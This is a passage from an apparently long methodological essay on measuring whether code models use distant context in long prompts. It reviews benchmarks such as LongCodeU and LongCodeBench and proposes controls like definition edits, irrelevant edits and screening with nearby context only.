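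The argument is sound as a criticism of single completion scores. On LongBench, for example, GPT-4o lost credit for adding lines after a correct answer, which had nothing to do with its understanding of the code. But five of LongCodeU's eight tasks still require the model to generate whole functions, and the score depends on how closely they match the originals. Average answer lengths in those tasks range from about 200 to 1,100 tokens, while a Python target in CrossCodeEval averages 13. A model that identifies the right function but copies it carelessly loses credit, so it would be simpler to ask for the function's name.

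Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 35.5 on LongCodeU, while Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7.6 billion parameters, averaged 37.1. It seems unlikely that Claude is worse at code comprehension, so the form of its answers may have lowered its score.

Li and colleagues conclude that performance drops dramatically beyond 32,000 tokens. That holds for many of their results, but not for GPT-4o on the task closest to distant dependencies, which asks for the functions that a given function calls:

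| Length of code in tokens | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000–32,000 | 75.6 | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| 32,000–64,000 | 67.3 | 43.9 | 25.5 |
| 64,000–128,000 | 74.6 | 37.5 | 10.0 |

GPT-4o's score fell most on listing the functions in the code, from 85.4 on the shortest inputs to 31.4 on the longest. Longer inputs usually contain more functions, so this task gets harder even for a model that reads every part of the input equally well.

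Testing understanding separately from generation also leaves out part of what completion tests. A model might correctly answer "Which function in this project converts an amount to cents?" and still not call that function when it completes the line. Giving the model both tasks with the same prompt would show whether it failed to find the function or found it but did not use it.

### Questions and repairs at up to a million tokens

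*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of task at much greater lengths. One part has 443 multiple-choice questions based on GitHub discussions, and the other asks for 600 bug fixes, checked by running tests. Both parts use prompts from 32,000 to one million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the questions was 65.5 percent at 32,000 tokens and 66.6 percent at 256,000. Over the same range, its success rate at fixing bugs fell from 29 to 3 percent. So a steady score on questions does not mean that a model can still use the code to write correct code of its own. Fixing bugs may require using more of the code, or the extra code may make it harder to write a precise change.

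Neither result isolates the effect of length, because the questions and bugs differ at each length. The question groups are also small. GPT-4.1 scored 72.6 percent on the 113 shortest prompts and 80.0 percent on the 50 longest, a difference of about one standard error.

Rando and colleagues found that general coding knowledge was enough to answer 64 percent of the questions they first generated. In the final filtering step, they removed every question that a GPT-4 model answered without seeing the repository. This lowered the scores of the seven models they had tested before that step by 9 to 15 points at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o lost the most, and CrossCodeEval's filter had a similar effect on the model that did the filtering.

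*LoCoBench* (2025) covers a similar range of lengths with 8,000 generated scenarios, including refactoring and bug investigation. These scenarios resemble a programmer's work more than a single lookup does, but a model could fail them for many more reasons.

### How robust are the question tests?

In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) reran LongCodeBench's questions without the answer options and used a second model to judge whether each answer agreed with the reference. Across the six models and all prompt lengths, accuracy on the Python questions fell by 15 to 38 percentage points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest drop, from 80.5 to 42.5 percent at 32,000 tokens.

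Lucky guesses explain only a little of this. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Claude's score of 80.5 percent would then mean it knew 74 percent of the answers. The options probably also helped models rule out wrong answers and work out what the question was about. The judge may also have been too strict, since a correct answer can differ from the reference in its details. In Java the gap was often much smaller. For example, GPT-4o fell only from 82.5 to 78.1 percent at 128,000 tokens.

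The paper also reports that shuffling the options lowers scores by a large amount, but it gives no scores for the original order. The scores from Rando and colleagues allow a rough comparison. With shuffled options, GPT-4o scored 2 to 4 points lower than in their study, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-405B scored slightly higher at every length. A large effect would be surprising, because Rando and colleagues had already randomised the position of the correct answer.

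The evidence on irrelevant code is also weak. Maharaj and colleagues inserted an unrelated piece of code at the start, middle or end of the prompt and described the models as brittle. Yet Llama-3.1-405B scored 76.3 to 78.1 percent on the Java questions with this code in a 128,000-token prompt, compared with 76.3 percent in the ordinary test. The inserted code did not resemble the answer, so it was a much milder distractor than those in the Apple tasks.

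A further experiment moved the relevant code instead, and so controlled distance with real code. These are the Java results at 128,000 tokens without answer options, as percentages of 114 questions:

| Model | Relevant code at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4-8B | 39.5 | 53.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.6 | 58.8 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 62.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 |

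All three models scored about equally well when the relevant code was at the end of the prompt. When it was at the start, Granite's score fell by 25 points and Llama's by 11, while the score of Qwen3, which reasons before it answers, fell by less than one.

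## Changing the distant definition, and a full set of controls

When a model copies a random string from 6,000 tokens back, the string must have come from the prompt, but real code contains few random strings. A definition edit gives much of the same certainty with real code. The experimenter changes a function's name, the order of its parameters or a field of a class, so that a different target line becomes correct, and leaves the nearby context unchanged. If the model writes the new form, it got it from the changed code, whereas a model that keeps the old form relied on something else, such as learned knowledge.

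Editing the distant definition has an advantage over removing it. Any change to a prompt can disrupt a borderline completion, but the model would seldom produce the new name by accident.

### One item in three versions

Here are three versions of the imports in the invented billing file, each with the target line that is then correct:

```python
# Original
from ledger.rounding import to_cents
from ledger.storage import save_draft
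# target: invoice.total = to_cents(subtotal + tax)

# Definition edit
from ledger.rounding import as_cents
from ledger.storage import save_draft
# target: invoice.total = as_cents(subtotal + tax)

# Irrelevant edit
from ledger.rounding import to_cents
from ledger.storage import store_draft
# target: invoice.total = to_cents(subtotal + tax)
```

In the second version, a model that writes `as_cents` has followed the edit. If it writes `to_cents`, it has produced a name that no longer appears in the prompt. If it writes `round`, it has done neither. The third version is the irrelevant edit recommended earlier as a control for chance changes.

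Let *A* be the set of items that the model completes correctly in the original version. For each item *i*, let $y_i^{\text{edit}}$ be the model's output after the definition edit and $r'_i$ the line that is now correct. The share of completions that follow the edit is

$$F = \frac{\#\{\, i \in A : y_i^{\text{edit}} = r'_i \,\}}{|A|}$$

Suppose a model completes 60 original items correctly. After the definition edit, it writes the new form on 42 of them, the old form on 12 and something else on 6, so *F* is 0.70. After the irrelevant edit, it still completes 57 of the 60 correctly. The other three completions changed even though the edit did not affect the correct answer, so perhaps half of the 6 outputs that matched neither form are noise too.

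Renaming a function and changing its parameters test slightly different things. The import line contains the function's name, so a model can follow a rename without reading the definition in `ledger/rounding.py`. Suppose the experimenter instead reverses the parameters of another function in the project, `add_tax(subtotal, rate)`. The import line doesn't show their order, so the model has to get it from the definition or another call.

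### Published experiments

No published study appears to have tested long-context code completion by editing definitions. Researchers have made similar edits to short programs and to repositories that coding agents work on.

The study by Weng and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest, though its prompts were short. Replacing a helper's current signature with an outdated one from the project's history amounts to editing the definition. After the replacement, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B switched to the outdated call in 15 of the 17 cases it had completed correctly (*F* = 0.88), and gpt-4.1-mini did so in 13 of 15 (*F* = 0.87). Neither model wrote the outdated call when the prompt contained no signature, so the outdated calls must have come from the snippet.

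The researchers also had to discard their first run, because labels in the prompt hinted at which snippet was current. Anyone who builds edited prompts should check for such hints.

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, edited short programs in a completion task. In one of their tests, a program assigns a variable twice. They gave the variable a random new name from the second assignment onwards, cut off the last quarter of the program and asked a model to finish it. They compared the results with those on the original program, using the average mutation effect:

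$$\text{AME} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| a_i^{\text{edit}} - a_i^{\text{orig}} \right|$$

Here *a* is 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The effect ranged from 18 to 34 percent across ten models on programming contest problems. Because the measure takes an absolute value, chance gains and chance losses both increase the effect. The measure also doesn't distinguish a completion that used the old name from one that failed for another reason.

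A model may ignore an edit even when it is close by. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) made 1,000 examples in which a line such as `len, print = print, len`, placed directly above a function, swaps the names of two built-in Python functions. Every model that they scored by likelihood gave a higher probability to code that ignored the swap. Chat models instead chose between two versions of the program, and picked the right one at most 18 percent of the time. These were models from 2023, and real programs rarely contain such swaps, but the result shows that a model can fail to follow an edit for reasons other than distance.

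*MWE-ECL* (2026) separates the two causes in ordinary language. It uses phrases such as "spill the beans", which a distant scene in a warehouse can make literal. One control asks directly about the distant scene, and another leaves the scene out to find the model's default reading. Models sometimes kept the default reading even when they could retrieve the distant evidence against it. For code, the direct question about the project suggested earlier would serve as the first control.

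Learned knowledge of popular libraries competes with the prompt in the same way. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) told small Llama 3 models that a function they had just used was now obsolete, but the models mostly kept using it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 real changes to Python libraries. Given a short description of the change, the models used the new interface at least partly in 74.64 percent of cases. Of those outputs, 42.55 percent ran, and adding the full documentation raised this to 66.36 percent. Among the failures to adopt the change, 16.4 percent used the old interface and 42.1 percent left out the required one. Experimenters should therefore count uses of the old interface separately from other failures.

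#### Edits to whole repositories

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, renamed 5, 10 or 19 symbols of Pydantic, a popular Python library, and recorded which names coding agents then used. With five renamed, the agents used only the new name for 30 percent of the symbols and mixed both names for 8 percent, so they kept the old name for about 62 percent. With ten renamed, they used only the new name for 18 percent and mixed both for 35 percent. An agent that mixes both names in one file has clearly noticed the edit, but a pass-or-fail score would not show this.

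The same researchers also built tasks in which eight groups of files each depended on one random value, with four tests per group. When they deleted the file that held a value, or replaced its contents with a stub of equal length, the typical agent failed exactly the four tests that needed the value. When they put the value in the prompt and moved it up to 200,000 characters from the instruction that used it, success rates stayed about the same, even for models without tools for rereading it. Nearly all these scores were at their maximum, so the experiment rules out only large effects of distance. The random values also make the experiment more like the synthetic retrieval tasks than like code completion.

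*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) made the relevant code harder to find without changing what the programs do. It routed imports through four intermediate files, disguised the file that needed repair and moved constants into separate data files. Across eight models, the share of bugs fixed fell from 66.8 to 49.8 percent, and agents opened an average of 13.2 files, up from 4.8. The agents had evidently benefited from direct clues. But the same repair is still correct after these edits, so they cannot show whether an agent follows a changed definition.

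### Making a fair edit

The biggest difficulty is that other code may use the same function. If the experimenter renames only the definition, earlier calls still use `to_cents`, and the program no longer runs. Those calls also make the model more likely to write the old name. When Weng and colleagues put both the old and new signatures in the prompt, Qwen still wrote the outdated call in 4 of the 17 cases and gpt-4.1-mini in 5, whichever signature came first.

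If the experimenter renames the earlier calls too, the program still works, but a model can copy the new name from one of them. Producing the new name therefore rules out learned knowledge as its source, but not similar code. In the best items, the target line contains the only call to the renamed function in the prompt. Ding and colleagues' rule of keeping only the first use of a missing name produces many such items if the prompt leaves out the code after the gap. For other items, the experimenter can delete the remaining callers.

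Static analysis handles most of the renaming. A parser can list every reference to the function, and a checker then reports any name that has no definition. Neither covers comments or documentation, so a plain text search for the old name is also needed. Leftover text can matter a great deal. When a written coding standard contradicted the surrounding code, the agents tested by Mohammadi and colleagues followed the standard in all 39 trials.

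Experimenters can't rename functions from outside libraries at their source, so *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) adds a line that gives the library function a new local name. Because the extra line might itself affect the model, a control version adds a similar block of unused code without renaming anything.

A name checker will not catch every completion that the edit breaks. Suppose `add_tax(subtotal, rate)` returns `subtotal * (1 + rate)`, so `add_tax(10, 0.2)` returns 12. After the experimenter reverses the parameters, the same call returns 2.2 without an error, and only a test reveals the mistake. A call that names its arguments, `add_tax(subtotal=subtotal, rate=rate)`, works in either order, so it is a valid completion but provides no evidence about whether the model noticed the edit.

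The experimenter can check each item by running both correct lines in both versions of the project. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), a study of instructions that change during a conversation, uses this check on renamed functions. Where both reference programs exist, each must pass under its own version of the task and fail under the other. The study also does not allow a program to define both names, because such a program would pass under either version.

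Strange new names cause a different problem when the grading requires a model to guess them. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) renamed everything in 111 tasks that ask a model to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave. The share that Claude Opus 4.8 got right fell from 28 to 18 percent. Most of that drop came from the grading, which required exact names that the task description often didn't mention. A model could guess a conventional name like `TypeOK`, but not its replacement, `Octvcq`. Grading the specifications by behaviour instead reduced Claude's drop to about 3 points and eliminated GPT-5's drop of 2 points.

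So the new name must appear in the prompt, and it should be one that a programmer might choose. For example, `to_cents` could fairly be replaced with `as_cents`, but not with an arbitrary string like `qzv_81`. Ideally, a model that sees only the nearby context would assign about the same probability to the new name as to the old one.

A target line may also have several correct forms, though *CARET* defends using a single reference line because a statement has far fewer equivalent forms than a function body. Tests accept most of these forms, but they may also accept code that never calls the function. In *CodeUpdateArena* (2024), which pairs invented changes to functions with programming tasks, the tests do not check whether a solution uses the changed function. An experimenter therefore needs to check both whether each completion passes the tests and which function it calls.

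### Adding the controls to an existing benchmark

These steps would work with the target lines of LCC, RepoBench or CrossCodeEval:

1. Run a strong model several times on each item with only the nearby context, for example the last 512 tokens, and label the items it solves.
2. Use static analysis to find the definition or import that the target line needs. Record its distance from the target line in tokens, and the distance to the nearest other appearance of the same name.
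3. Run the model under test on the original prompt.
4. Delete the definition. In a separate run, replace it with unrelated code of the same length.
5. Move the definition to just before the nearby context, and put the displaced code where the definition was.
6. Edit the definition and every other use of the name. In a separate run, make an irrelevant edit of similar size.

Step 2 prevents a common misreading. If the import is 6,000 tokens back but another call to `to_cents` is 600 tokens back, a correct completion does not show that the model can use code 6,000 tokens away. Moving real code in step 5 can break the program, so it is safer to move the definition as a commented snippet, which is how RepoBench supplies cross-file code. Every run uses the same items, which allows the paired analysis described earlier.

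The model under test also needs its own run with only the nearby context. Each pattern of results then points to an explanation:

| Explanation | Nearby context only | Original prompt | Definition replaced | Definition moved close | Name edited everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the distant definition | Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Correct | New name |
| Copies distant similar code, or can use either source | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | New name |
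| Copies a call in the nearby context | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | New name |
| Guesses a predictable name | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Old name |
| Memorised test code | Either | Correct | Correct | Correct | Old name |
| Cannot use a definition that far away | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Neither, or old name |
| Item too hard, or answer in the wrong form | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Neither |

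Running the test again with the other calls deleted can separate the two cases in the second row. If the model still follows the edit, it can use the definition when there are no other calls to rely on. If it fails, it depended on those calls.

Real results will be less tidy, so the table works best with the repeated attempts described earlier. A model may also combine sources, for instance by taking the name from the import and the arguments from a similar call. *When Names Disappear* (2025) recommends that renaming studies report the change in score and its uncertainty, and doing so would help here too.

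### Memorised test code

A model that has seen the billing project in training may recognise the file and recall the target line. This row has "either" in the "nearby context only" column because a few lines may not be enough to identify the file. If they aren't, the model succeeds only when it has more of the file, so recall can look like use of long context. Replacing the definition leaves the rest of the file recognisable, so the model still succeeds by writing `to_cents`, although that name is no longer in the prompt.

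A lower score after renaming is much weaker evidence of memorisation. To measure how much of the loss comes from memorisation, Bisharat and colleagues trained copies of two open models on different halves of their tasks, so that each task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. Training on a task raised the probability that the model gave to its reference solution, and renaming removed about half of that gain. But renaming also lowered scores on tasks that the copy had not trained on, by 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 1.3 points for Gemma 4 31B. Unfamiliar names can therefore lower a model's score even when it has not memorised the task.

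If the model still produces the old name, that is better evidence that it remembers the test file, but it may have guessed the name. Of the 333 names that the TLA+ tasks required but did not mention, 77 followed conventions such as `TypeOK`. To distinguish guessing from recall, the experimenter needs to test the model on comparable code that it can't have seen. If it predicts names equally well there, memory of the test file isn't needed to explain its success.

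*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) shows why this comparison is necessary. Models improved the names in code reconstructed from compiled programs, and the researchers scrambled parts of the input to see how much of the improvement survived. They included functions written after they had fixed their analysis plan, which no released model could have memorised. Even on these functions, destroying the information about how data moves through the function changed the improvement by only 0.001. Without them, such a small change could easily have been mistaken for a sign of memorisation.

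Definition edits offer some protection against future memorisation, because the edited project doesn't exist in any public repository. That protection ends if the benchmark's makers publish one fixed set of edits and later models train on it. Generating new names for each evaluation would preserve the protection.

### Limits of screening

Screening out items that a model can solve from nearby code leaves a harder and less typical sample. Suppose the 60 correct items in the earlier example came from 1,000 randomly chosen lines, of which 120 remained after screening. The model followed the edit on 42 items, which is 70 percent of the 60 but only 4.2 percent of the original lines. A programmer who wants to know how often a completion tool will use a distant definition needs both figures, so benchmark makers should report how many items they removed.

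One attempt per item is a poor screen for items that a model can solve from nearby code. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving an item this way, a screen with one attempt keeps the item 80 percent of the time, and a screen with five attempts keeps it 33 percent of the time. Some of the remaining items are therefore still predictable from nearby code, and a new run with only that context will solve a few of them.

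Selecting items that a model can solve with the definition present causes a different bias. For example, Weng and colleagues dropped two of the 19 original cases. When Qwen saw the outdated signature, it wrote the outdated call 79 percent of the time on all 19 cases and 88 percent of the time on the remaining 17. *F* is similarly selective, since it counts only items that the model first completes correctly.

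The choice of screening model also affects which items remain. A weak model leaves in items that stronger models can guess, as happened with CrossCodeEval's 1B filter. But a strong model may guess `to_cents` from the comment about rounding, so the item is removed even though a weaker model would have needed the import.

Any screen also goes out of date as models improve and train on newer code. Repeating it with a stronger model each year would keep out predictable items, but it would change the test, so scores from different years would no longer be comparable. It is better to keep the full set of items fixed, run every new model separately with only the nearby context, and update the labels instead of deleting items.
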